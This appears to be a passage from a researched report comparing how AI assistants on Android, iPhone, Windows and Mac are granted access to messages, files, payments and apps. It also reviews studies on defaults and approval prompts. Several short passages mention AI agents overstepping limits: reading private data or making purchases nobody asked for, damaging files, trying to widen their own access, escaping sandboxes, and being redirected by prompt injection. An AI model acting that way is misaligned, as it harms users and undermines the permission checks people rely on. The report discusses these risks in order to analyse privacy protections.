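The limit on apps is the firmest of these rules because the virtual window enforces it whatever Gemini does. The rule about purchases is weaker because Google says only that Gemini "is designed to require" confirmation.

The "View progress" button lets the user watch Gemini at work. If the user moves to another app, a small notice that they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. This makes it hard for a task to run unseen while the phone is in use, but it helps less if the phone is in a pocket.

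The promised history would cover that case, because it would appear in Android's Privacy Dashboard and include assistants other than Gemini. But it would go back only 24 hours, so someone who discovers on Friday that Gemini opened the wrong app on Wednesday would find no record of it.

### Magic Cue

Gemini waits for a request before starting an automated task. Google's announcement also covers Magic Cue, which works in the background and offers information when it might be useful. If someone texts the user to ask where dinner is, Magic Cue might show the restaurant's address without being asked.

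To do this, the software must examine personal data before it knows whether the user wants help. Google says it protects this data with Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android, and with Private AI Compute, a protected system on its servers. The user decides whether to share the result, for example by tapping the suggestion that puts the address in the reply to Lisa.

The user controls what leaves Magic Cue by tapping, but Magic Cue has already read the user's data by then. A user who objects to this reading has to turn the feature off.

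### Gemini's settings

The Gemini app has a "Connected Apps" page where users decide which apps and services Gemini can use. According to the anoni.net community, EFF likes that users have to opt in but finds the page hard to reach. Signal, which has no Gemini integration, does not appear on the page.

"Device Assistance" in Connected Apps gives Gemini access to notifications, which can still expose Signal messages. Gemini also needs Device Assistance for simple tasks such as setting a timer, so EFF thinks most people already have it on.

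These permissions are poorly combined. Setting a timer requires no private information, but a user who wants to set one by voice has to accept a setting that exposes messages from every app that shows them in notifications. Turning off Device Assistance protects the messages but also disables voice timers. An earlier EFF guide described another way to stop the Google app from reading messages, which was to revoke its notification access in Android's settings.

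Another setting, "Use screen and app data", lets Gemini use what is on the user's screen. This permission applies to every app and lasts until the user turns it off. If the user opens Signal and asks Gemini about the screen, Gemini may have access to the conversation. The virtual window doesn't prevent this, because Gemini is using the screen that the user has open.

EFF wants Google to let users switch off notification reading and screen access for individual apps. iPhone owners have had a comparable control for Siri AI since October. On Android, a user who wants to keep Gemini from accessing Signal has to turn off both features for every app.

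### The July 2025 change

In June 2025 Google emailed Android users to say that from 7 July Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off".

The Gemini Apps Activity setting saves a user's conversations with Gemini and lets Google use them to improve its products. Before the change, turning it off also stopped Gemini from working with these apps. Afterward, a user could turn it off and still ask Gemini to call a contact or send them a WhatsApp message, without letting Google keep a long-term record of the request.

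Google presented this as an improvement for privacy, and it was for many people, who no longer had to save their history to have a useful assistant. Google also said it would not use these conversations to train its models or have people review them while the setting was off, although it would keep them for up to 72 hours.

But some users had turned off Gemini Apps Activity because they wanted less to do with Gemini, and doing so no longer blocked its access to apps. The email said they could turn off the connections in another part of the settings, and that any connection they had already turned off would stay off. It did not clearly explain which settings to change to keep Gemini out of these apps altogether, and several news reports treated the announcement as a warning.

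Google could have left the connections off for everyone who had disabled Gemini Apps Activity and invited them to opt in, rather than turning the connections on for anyone who didn't object. This would have respected both groups of users, though fewer people would have used the new feature.

### ChatGPT on the same phone

A user who prefers ChatGPT can install it on an Android phone and make it the default digital assistant. ChatGPT then opens with the gesture or button that would otherwise open Gemini. Some kinds of access depend on this choice, some are available to any app, and others remain unavailable whatever the user chooses.

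| Access | Gemini | ChatGPT, installed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, calendar and location | Through permissions and Connected Apps | Through approval prompts, if the app asks |
| Notifications | Through Device Assistance | Through a separate settings page, if the app supports it |
| The screen at the moment the user summons the assistant | Through "Use screen and app data" | Only as the default assistant |
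| Text messages and call records | Through Google's own connections | Google Play's rules generally require default status |
| Functions that other apps declare | In private preview in May 2026 | Only if the phone's maker builds it in or Android's approved list includes it |
| Apps in Gemini's virtual window | Selected apps | No |

When the user summons the default assistant, Android can give it the text on the screen and a screenshot. The user can turn off either. An app can also keep its contents from the assistant by marking its window as secure, much as Signal does with Recall on Windows. The assistant's developer still has to build features that use the text and screenshot.

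Being the default assistant matters less for taking action. According to Google's reference, an assistant that the user summons over an app can identify the functions of that screen, but it still needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to run them. If the user summons ChatGPT over the booking app, it may therefore be able to read the reservation and explain how to change it, while the user makes the change.

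On Android, a user can also give an ordinary app access as an accessibility service, which can read the screen and press buttons for people who cannot see or touch it. An assistant with this access could operate the booking app directly, but it would work on the user's real screen rather than in a separate virtual window, as Gemini does. Google Play restricts which apps may use accessibility services and for what purposes.

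Some of these limits have sound security reasons. Many people who make malicious apps would like to control users' banking apps, and a user may not be able to tell a careful assistant from a dangerous one. Still, Google and the phone's maker decide which assistants get access, however good another company's security record is. Google says it wants Android to be an open platform where outside developers can build their own trusted assistants, but it chose who could take part in its preview of AppFunctions.

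On an iPhone, ChatGPT can work through Siri. After the user sets up an extension, Siri can send ChatGPT a question, a photo or a document. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says that the phone may ask before it sends a request and that users can turn these prompts off. Apple also hides the phone's IP address from ChatGPT, which protects the user but makes Siri an intermediary between the user and ChatGPT. In Apple's examples, ChatGPT writes a poem about dragons, suggests recipes for the fruit in a photo and summarises a home inspection report, while Siri finds things in the user's apps.

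### Samsung's chosen partners

A company can also get deeper access through an agreement with a phone maker. With the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, Samsung replaced its own assistant, Bixby, with Gemini as the assistant that opens when the user holds down the side button. It also connected Gemini to Samsung apps such as Calendar, Notes and Reminder.

A year later Samsung added Perplexity to the Galaxy S26. Users can summon it by saying "Hey Plex", and Samsung built it into several of its own apps, including Notes, Clock, Gallery, Reminder and Calendar. An ordinary app from the store cannot get either kind of access. Android gives only system software the permission for efficient, always-on listening for a wake phrase, and only Samsung can build an assistant into Samsung's apps.

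The agreement gives Galaxy owners another capable assistant and makes them less dependent on Google. But Samsung chose the partner, and it had its own commercial interests. Owners who would prefer ChatGPT in those apps have no setting to switch to it.

Unlike Apple, Samsung offers a setting that limits Galaxy AI to processing data on the device, and EFF wants Apple to offer something similar, according to the anoni.net community. Turning it on disables the Galaxy AI features that need a server, so users don't have to work out which ones those are.

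## What can assistants reach on Windows PCs and Macs?

Programs on a computer have traditionally started with much of their user's own authority, whereas a phone app starts in a sandbox and needs permission for each kind of additional access. If the user can open last year's tax return, a game they installed on the computer can open it too, without asking permission.

Windows file permissions were designed when the main worry was other people using the same computer. Each file has an access control list, which names the accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to open the file, Windows checks the list against the account the program is running under. This keeps two people who share a computer out of each other's documents, but it does little to protect users from their own programs, which all run under the user's account.

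Microsoft and Apple added limits later and had to leave gaps so that older software would still work. For years, Windows users could set camera and microphone access for each app only if the app came from the Microsoft Store. Microsoft began testing the same control for all desktop programs in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 is getting a much-needed change to privacy settings*.

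The older design on PCs and Macs has an advantage for people who don't want the built-in assistant, because they can usually give any developer's assistant the kind of access that Android reserves for approved ones. They may also give it much more access than it needs.

### A separate account for the agent

In October 2025 Microsoft announced an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through programs on a PC. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how Windows creates a separate account for the agent, as it would for another person. If the agent ran under the user's own account, it could open all of the user's files.

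The access control lists then apply to the agent too. A user can share a folder with the agent's account, as they would with a relative or colleague, and can stop sharing it later. The account is a standard one without administrator rights. Because the agent has its own account, an investigator should also be able to tell whether the agent or the user deleted a missing file.

The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can write a letter while the agent sorts photos, and the agent has only a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says the workspace is more efficient for common tasks than a virtual machine, which simulates a second computer.

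To start a task, the user selects "Take Action" in Copilot and can attach a file or folder. Copilot then creates the desktop and begins. Microsoft (2025) says the user can review what the agent has done, or take over, at any time.

### Agent connectors and the on-device registry

An agent can also use a Windows program through an agent connector, without clicking through the program's windows. Connectors are the Windows counterpart of declared app functions. The developer writes a small piece of software that offers certain actions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The developer lists the connector in the on-device registry, a Windows directory where agents can find it.

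Every call to a connector passes through a part of Windows that handles identity, permissions, consent and logging, according to TechSpective (2025). In the dinner example, an agent could use a calendar connector to move Thursday's entry to Friday, and Windows would log the request.

Microsoft has built its own connectors. It says one lets agents find and organise files through File Explorer, and another lets them change system settings, for example by switching to dark mode.

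A connector is also a risk in itself, because somebody else wrote it. A badly made calendar connector running with the user's full authority could expose the user's documents even if the agent had no access to them. Windows therefore runs the connectors in the registry in a contained environment by default, according to Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*.

### The defaults in the Windows preview

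Microsoft's support page, as revised in December 2025, describes the rules for the test versions of Windows that include these features. The main setting, "Experimental agentic features", is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. A parent who turns it on to try Copilot Actions on the family PC also turns it on for the children's accounts.

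Turning on the setting doesn't give an agent the user's files. When an agent wants files from the user's personal folders, Windows asks for consent. The user can manage the answer on a settings page for each agent, which has three choices:

- "Allow always"
- "Ask every time"
- "Never allow"

Each choice covers reading and writing in six folders as a group: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A user who wants help sorting holiday photos must therefore also give the agent access to the folder that holds their tax returns. "Ask every time" limits when the agent has access, but each approval still covers all six folders. Moving Documents to another drive doesn't prevent access, because Windows keeps track of where these folders are.

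Attaching a single file or folder to a task gives the agent narrower access, but the user has to know in advance what the agent will need. For example, someone who asks Copilot to find a lost booking confirmation can't attach the file because they don't know where it is.

Under Microsoft's own stricter principles, an agent's privileges "should be granular, specific and time bound". A permission for six folders is not very granular, and "Allow always" has no time limit. Microsoft promised more detailed controls before general release, so the gap may be temporary.

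### What the agent can reach without the folders

An agent whose user has chosen "Never allow" still has access by default to every app that is available to all users. To prevent this, Microsoft suggests installing an app only for particular people, or specifically for the agent.

The agent may be able to open an app without being able to reach the user's data in it. Most programs keep sign-ins and saved data in the user's profile, where the agent has only limited access. For example, it could probably start the mail program but would find no mailbox until somebody signed in.

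The agent can also open any folder that every signed-in account can open, such as the public folders that people on a shared PC use to exchange files. Folders on a second hard drive often have the same permissions. Someone who keeps family documents on such a drive might choose "Never allow" and wrongly assume that the agent can't see them. Windows Latest points out that a folder's security properties show which groups of accounts have access, but few people look there.

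### Two defaults that Microsoft reversed

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a searchable record of screen snapshots, for its new Copilot+ PCs and planned to have it on by default.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, found that an early version of Recall kept the text from its snapshots in a database that was readable while the user was signed in. This was a serious problem because Windows programs run with the user's authority, so a malicious program could read private messages and bank statements the user had opened earlier, all collected in one place.

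On 7 June 2024, less than two weeks before the computers went on sale, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft then postponed the release, and Recall did not become generally available until April 2025. Some developers still wanted their own control over it, and Signal began blocking it in May 2025.

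The second reversal concerned the six folders. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot Actions would have access to folders such as Documents and Desktop during the preview, and would need the user's authorisation only for data elsewhere. Windows Latest (2025) reported in November that turning on the experimental setting gave read and write access to the folders.

The outlet asked Microsoft for a statement, and on 5 December Microsoft revised its support page to describe the consent request. This looks much more like a change of default than a clarification, because the October announcement plainly described access without a request, and the revised page ties the new choices to a particular test build. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* instead treats the revision as a clarification of what Microsoft had intended all along.

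Both reversals came after public criticism and before most people had the feature. They changed what happens if a user does nothing, but did much less to narrow what a user agrees to. Once turned on, Recall still collects snapshots across most apps, and users still grant access to the six folders as a set.

### What changed after June 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which can set much narrower limits than the six-folder permission. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows blocks the rest. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says the aim is to let agents do useful work without "the full authority of the user's session".

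The containers vary in how strongly they isolate an agent. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session, which is fast enough for an agent that writes and tests code. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard, so it can't type into the user's windows or read what the user has copied. The first release of session isolation supported only background work that needs no desktop. Microsoft also plans containers based on small virtual machines, because research has shown that AI models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

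Microsoft made the containers generally available on 7 October 2026. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files but only read the server's settings. If it tries to change the settings as a shortcut, Windows should stop it. The agent can't give itself more access because it doesn't control the list of permitted resources.

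This is close to least privilege for a task whose needs are clear in advance. But the developer or an organisation's administrator writes the list, and the person using the agent may never see it. Containers are also optional. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, with tools that "can run inside containers". If the developer doesn't use containers, the agent may still have the old, broad authority.

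Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* that Microsoft plans to give administrators more control by letting them manage some of the containers through Intune, its service for controlling an organisation's devices.

Microsoft said in October that Copilot would also be able to use information from the PC and take actions there, with the user's permission. *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* (Nová, 2026) reports that this information includes local files and recent activity, and that Copilot will be able to move files and change settings. The new features should reach Copilot+ PCs in the coming months. The permission requirement will protect users better if they can allow or refuse each of these things separately.

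Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft's Copilot app for work, already has a related setting. *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026) shows how to let the agent take actions automatically, either for one account or for everyone on the computer. This setting gives standing permission to act, whereas the folder choices concern access to data.

### How macOS protects data

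The Mac began in a similar position. Programs from outside Apple's App Store don't have to run in a sandbox, and they could once open nearly all of the user's data. Apple has since put certain kinds of data behind a consent system called Transparency, Consent and Control.

The system first covered data such as contacts and calendars. In 2018 Apple extended it to data from Mail, Messages and Safari, and to programs that control other apps. A year later Apple added the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

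macOS shows a separate approval prompt the first time a program tries to open each of these folders, so a Mac user can let an assistant into Downloads and keep it out of Documents. The Windows preview doesn't allow this. The user's choice lasts until they change it in System Settings. Apple made an exception in 2024, when it added regular reminders about apps that record the screen.

Full Disk Access removes most of these separate barriers at once. Backup and antivirus programs need it because they have to read everything. The user has to find the program in a list in System Settings and turn on the permission, usually with an administrator's password. A program can't get it through an ordinary prompt.

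Full Disk Access covers data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Apple's Home app, as well as Time Machine backups, which may contain files the user deleted long ago. It also covers some administrative settings for everyone who uses the Mac. Passwords in Apple's Keychain are encrypted separately, so this permission alone doesn't reveal them.

A user can also give an assistant Full Disk Access by accident. Programs that run in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, generally use Terminal's permissions. If a developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago for a backup script, any coding agent they start there today has it too.

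### ChatGPT in Messages

OpenAI's Messages plugin for the Mac can search, summarise and send texts. It needs AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access permissions, according to Sataua.

AppleScript is Apple's language for giving commands to other apps, and macOS prompts the user for permission for each app that a program tries to control. Accessibility, like its Android counterpart, lets a program press buttons and type in other apps. Full Disk Access lets a program read the protected file where the Mac stores old messages.

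Suppose the user writes, "Find out whether Lisa prefers Friday or Saturday, and tell her I've moved dinner." ChatGPT looks up the conversation with Lisa, works out the answer and drafts a message. By default, the user must approve each message before ChatGPT sends it. The user can also give standing permission for a particular chat, which lets ChatGPT send messages there without asking again.

Limiting the permission to one chat is sensible because a mistaken message can't reach the user's boss or landlord, but it limits only who receives the message. The user may have had dinner plans in mind when granting the permission, but it would also cover a message about money or a family illness six months later.

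OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't index the user's messages and opens them only when a request calls for it. If this works as described, ChatGPT will read far less than it could.

These limits depend on OpenAI's software, and the ones macOS enforces are much looser. Once the user turns on Full Disk Access, macOS lets ChatGPT open Lisa's messages even if the user hasn't asked about her. It also lets ChatGPT open the user's email, browsing history and backups, none of which the plugin needs. A programming error, a successful prompt injection or a later change in OpenAI's policy could lead ChatGPT to use that extra access. Proton, which sells private email and storage, also raised Full Disk Access as a wider security concern.

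If the user stores a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, text that ChatGPT read from Messages may also remain there until the user deletes it, and ChatGPT may use it for "Memories", the facts it keeps about a user for later conversations.

OpenAI could hardly have requested less access, because Apple provides no permission limited to reading Messages, let alone one conversation. A developer who wants to search old texts has to request a permission designed for backup software, and only Apple can add a narrower one. When Sataua asked whether Apple was considering more safeguards, the company did not immediately respond.

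Demand for such access is growing. Lookout analysed more than 420 million iPhone and Android apps and found that AI-related apps had gained permissions and capabilities over the past year.

### The four systems compared

The table covers Siri AI on the iPhone, Gemini on Android, agents in the Windows preview, and an assistant such as ChatGPT that the user installs on a Mac. A permission "expires" if it ends without the user having to withdraw it. Approval for a single action expires, but none of the standing permissions has an end date.

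| Access | System | Default | Who can change it | Narrowest grant | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | iPhone | Off until the user turns on Siri AI, then on | User | The whole Messages app | No |
| Messages | Android | On for many users since July 2025, unless they disconnected it | User | One messaging app, but notification access covers all apps | No |
| Messages | Windows | No general access; an app can offer a connector | Administrator for the feature, user for each connector | One connector | Only with "Ask every time" |
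| Messages | Mac | Off | User, usually with an administrator's password | To read, the whole disk; to send, one message | Reading: no. Sending: yes, unless the user allows the whole chat |
| Files | iPhone | Off until the user turns on Siri AI, then on | User | One app's files | No |
| Files | Android | Only what the user attaches or connects | User | One attached file | An attachment serves one conversation; a connection stays |
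| Files | Windows | Feature off; once on, Windows asks | Administrator for the feature, user for each agent | One attached file; otherwise all six folders | Only with "Ask every time" |
| Files | Mac | macOS asks about protected folders | User | One file or folder | No, for a folder |
| Payments | iPhone | Siri asks before actions the system considers risky | Apple sets the minimum; developers can make it stricter | One action | Yes |
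| Payments | Android | Google designed Gemini to ask before a purchase | Google | One purchase | Yes |
| Payments | Windows | Copilot Actions may ask before a sensitive step | Microsoft | One step | Yes |
| Payments | Mac | No general permission for payments; Apple Pay needs the user's authentication | The assistant's maker, or Apple for Apple Pay | One purchase | Yes, with Apple Pay; otherwise it depends on the assistant |
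| Control of apps | iPhone | Off until the user turns on Siri AI, then on in apps that support it | User and app developer | One app | No |
| Control of apps | Android | Off until the user allows an app | User, among the apps Google has selected | One app | Only with "Ask every time" |
| Control of apps | Windows | Feature off; once on, the agent can use apps installed for all users | Administrator | One app, if the administrator installs it only for the agent | No |
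| Control of apps | Mac | Off | User | One app through AppleScript; Accessibility covers all apps | No |

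## Can users overrule the defaults?

Users can turn off most of what an assistant may read or do on all four systems. That gives them control only if they use the switches, and there is a simple argument that most of them won't:

1. The vendor sets the default.
2. Most users leave it alone.
3. The assistant acts under that default in many apps.
4. So for most users, the vendor decides what the assistant may touch.

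The conclusion is about who holds power in practice. The vendor clearly sets the default, at least on a phone that people buy for themselves, and can later change it.

The AI company Anthropic did this with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve its actions one by one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews the actions instead. Users who had pinned a setting kept it, while those who had never chosen one got a notice and their sessions changed automatically.

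### Do people leave defaults alone?

The broadest evidence comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 58 datasets from earlier studies, with 73,675 participants in total. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something, such as organ donation or a pension plan, with people who had to opt out. Having to opt out, rather than in, raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points.

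The results varied widely. The default had the expected effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer decisions, and when people saw them as a recommendation or the status quo. An assistant on a new phone fits this description well, so its defaults may have a stronger effect than average. However, the search for studies ended in May 2017, long before assistants could search years of messages.

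White (2021) also stresses this variation in *The Limits of Defaults*, and time to think seems to explain some of it. In the paper's four experiments, short decision times made defaults more powerful, and the default's advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer. People setting up a new phone are usually in a hurry to use it, and those who never open the settings page spend no time on the decision.

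A field experiment on search engines is closer to the case of an assistant's settings, because it tracked people's use of real software for two months. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. When the researchers asked one group to choose a default and helped them set it, only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing.

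The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. These users could then switch back, but Bing's share among them was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. Using a model, the researchers estimated that switching costs were close to zero but classed 34% of users as persistently inattentive.

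Many participants didn't change their search engine back, even though they saw it every time they searched. People get no such reminder that an assistant has permission to read their messages, so they should be even less likely to change that setting. On the other hand, many people have only a weak preference between search engines (an offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%), while some care a lot about who reads their messages. The participants were also richer and better educated than American adults overall, and the researchers warn that switching may be harder on phones.

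The American antitrust case against Google shows how much a default can be worth. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. The court found, according to Allcott and colleagues, that Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Google would have little reason to pay so much if users readily chose for themselves. But the payments don't prove that users are stuck with a search engine they dislike. The experiment suggests that the default is valuable mainly because it keeps people from ever trying Bing.

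### Strict defaults wear away faster

Claude Code users often changed a default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

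These users are mostly software developers, who know how to edit a settings file. But they also had a strong reason to look at the settings, because the default kept interrupting them. A default that lets an assistant search messages in the background never interrupts users, so it gives them no such reason.

Vendors also have much more reason to promote a feature than to remind people that they can turn it off. Apple, for example, prompts iPhone owners to try Siri AI after the update. The claim that most users leave defaults alone therefore holds best for permissive settings that don't interrupt people. A strict setting that repeatedly prompts people can lose much of its effect within months.

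### One setting, many apps

A default search engine affects one activity, while the default for Siri AI covers many apps at once, each of which may contain thousands of items.

Software can also use a standing permission far more often than the user realises. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In about three quarters of these requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running. Many requests were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection, and the apps studied were ordinary ones rather than assistants. Still, users who accept a default rarely see when software later relies on it.

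### An illustration with 100 million users

As an invented example, suppose 100 million people have an assistant that can search their messages, and 5% of them change the setting, whichever way it starts. Message access would be on for 5 million people if they had to opt in, and for 95 million if they had to opt out. The vendor's choice of default alone would account for that difference of 90 million people. If the default instead had the average effect from the meta-analysis, the difference would be about 27 million people.

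Suppose that 40 million of these people want the feature, and that everyone who changes the setting does so to get what they want.

| Default | Access on | Want it but don't have it | Have it but don't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 5 million | 35 million | 0 |
| Opt-out | 95 million | 0 | 55 million |

Both defaults leave many people with the wrong setting. If 60 million wanted the feature, opt-out would produce fewer mismatches than opt-in. But turning the feature on for someone who doesn't want it is the more serious mistake, because switching it off later can't undo the reading the assistant has already done. Someone who wants the feature but doesn't have it loses some convenience until they turn it on.

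### Do approval prompts give the decision back?

A permissive default would matter less if the assistant asked before each sensitive step and users thought before answering. Research on phones gives little reason to expect this.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. Users had to accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

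Android now asks for sensitive permissions while the app is in use, which gives users more context. A week-long study by Wijesekera and colleagues shows why this helps and where its limits are. At the end of the week, the researchers showed 36 participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Thirty participants would have blocked at least one request. Overall, participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they saw, most often because the app didn't seem to need the access.

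People do have views about access when they are shown it. But apps used sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person, and no one could answer that many prompts. Asking only the first time doesn't solve the problem, because a user may approve of an app reading their location while they look at a map but object when it does so at night.

AI agents have the same problem. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could not inspect or control very well. The researchers found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

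According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more telling test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

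Anthropic published these results to justify asking users less often, and the testers were not risking their own work. The fall over a session looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt soonest. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

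Phone owners have more in common with the 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), who came from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass when the user had asked for neither. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreach.

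Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching requests.

No task required the assistant to read private messages, yet 12 of the 34 people who had to approve each action separately let it do so. In the group with rules, 10 of the 35 people had blocked this in advance with "never" and two had allowed it. The assistant asked the other 23, and 17 said yes. It therefore read private messages for 19 people in this group, or 54%, compared with 35% in the group without rules.

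Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had. The simulation involved no real messages or money, and the comparison was not fully random because the later recruits all went into the group with rules. Still, the study suggests that a settings page full of "Ask every time" may reassure people more than it protects them. An attacker can exploit people's habit of approving requests to get permission for a harmful action.

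### Could better prompts help?

Bad prompts may explain some of these failures. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With a short conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24% with the researchers' own design, which repeated the user's original instruction, showed the exact action and explained its combined effect with earlier steps.

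That is a large improvement, but people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, someone who answered thirty such prompts a day would spend more than 15 minutes a day doing so. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a plain log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The additional gain from the new layout could be due to chance.

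A vendor could also ask fewer, broader questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect ordinary disagreement about how to write a program, but the difference shows that the same people can be critical when a question deserves their attention. Limiting access in advance can reduce the number of questions further. In every case the vendor designs the prompt and decides when it appears, so good prompts return power to users only if the vendor wants them to.

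### Preference or inertia?

Users may keep a default because they like it. The search experiment partly supports this objection, since almost all Google users picked Google when they had to choose a search engine. Experienced Claude Code users may also have known what they were doing when they stopped approving each step. Anthropic found that they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some were supervising the agent's work instead of approving it in advance.

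A vendor could test whether users overrule the defaults by randomly turning the assistant's message access on for some new users and off for others. If about the same share of both groups had it on after several months, users would be following their own preferences. A large remaining gap would be due to the default.

The vendor could then show everyone what the assistant had read and how it had used the information, and require them to choose a setting. People who changed their setting at that point had probably kept the old one through inertia. Asking them first whether they thought the setting was on would also help, because people who don't know have hardly chosen it.

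The timing of the choice matters. In the search experiment, 58% of Google users in one group accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of them kept it when they then had to choose without payment. Among people who had not tried Bing before choosing, 1.2% chose it. A choice during phone set-up therefore reflects what people expect of an assistant they have never used. Vendors could easily run such tests, and regulators need the results because, as Kandula (2026) points out in *Competition by Design*, there is still little evidence on whether choice screens change markets.

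### Does competition discipline vendors?

Customers may leave a vendor if its defaults are bad enough. But according to the court's findings, Google's own experiments suggested that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing significant revenue, even though Google has long argued that its competitors are "only a click away". If people don't leave a search engine over worse results, which they can see, they are unlikely to leave an assistant because it reads too much in the background.

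Replacing a built-in assistant is also harder than replacing a default search engine. An iPhone owner can change search engines in a minute, but no rival assistant can get all of Siri's access, so an owner dissatisfied with Siri may have to buy another phone.

Public criticism has had more visible effects. Microsoft made Recall opt-in and added a consent request for the six folders, and Apple introduced Excluded Apps after EFF called for such a control. In each case, a few researchers, journalists or campaigners noticed something that most users had not. Public criticism does constrain vendors, but it works best on changes that outsiders can detect and explain.

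The argument that defaults give vendors power therefore holds, but more narrowly than stated at the start. A vendor decides for most users when a default is permissive and operates without their noticing, but has less power when the default annoys people or attracts bad publicity.

### The people whose messages are read

Even a user who studies every setting and answers every prompt carefully can consent only for themselves. Lisa wrote half of the conversation about dinner, and the assistant on her friend's phone can read her half without her consent.

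In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as Wijesekera and colleagues summarise it, a privacy violation occurs when personal information is used in ways that defy people's expectations. If Lisa tells a friend about an illness, she may expect the friend to mention it to a partner. She probably doesn't expect a company's software to find it in a search two years later, or to store it with other facts about her friend.

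Lisa's friend could always have reread or copied her messages, which is a good defence of a search that runs on the friend's phone and shows the result only to the friend. The defence is much weaker when the text goes to a server, stays in an assistant's memory or helps the assistant to act, because the information then reaches someone Lisa didn't choose or serves a purpose she couldn't foresee.

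Lisa's exposure also depends on other people's defaults, whatever her own settings are. Suppose she writes regularly to ten friends, who each choose their settings independently. If message access is opt-in and 5% of users turn it on, there is a 40% chance that at least one friend's assistant can read her messages. If it is opt-out and 5% turn it off, at least one friend's assistant can almost certainly read them.

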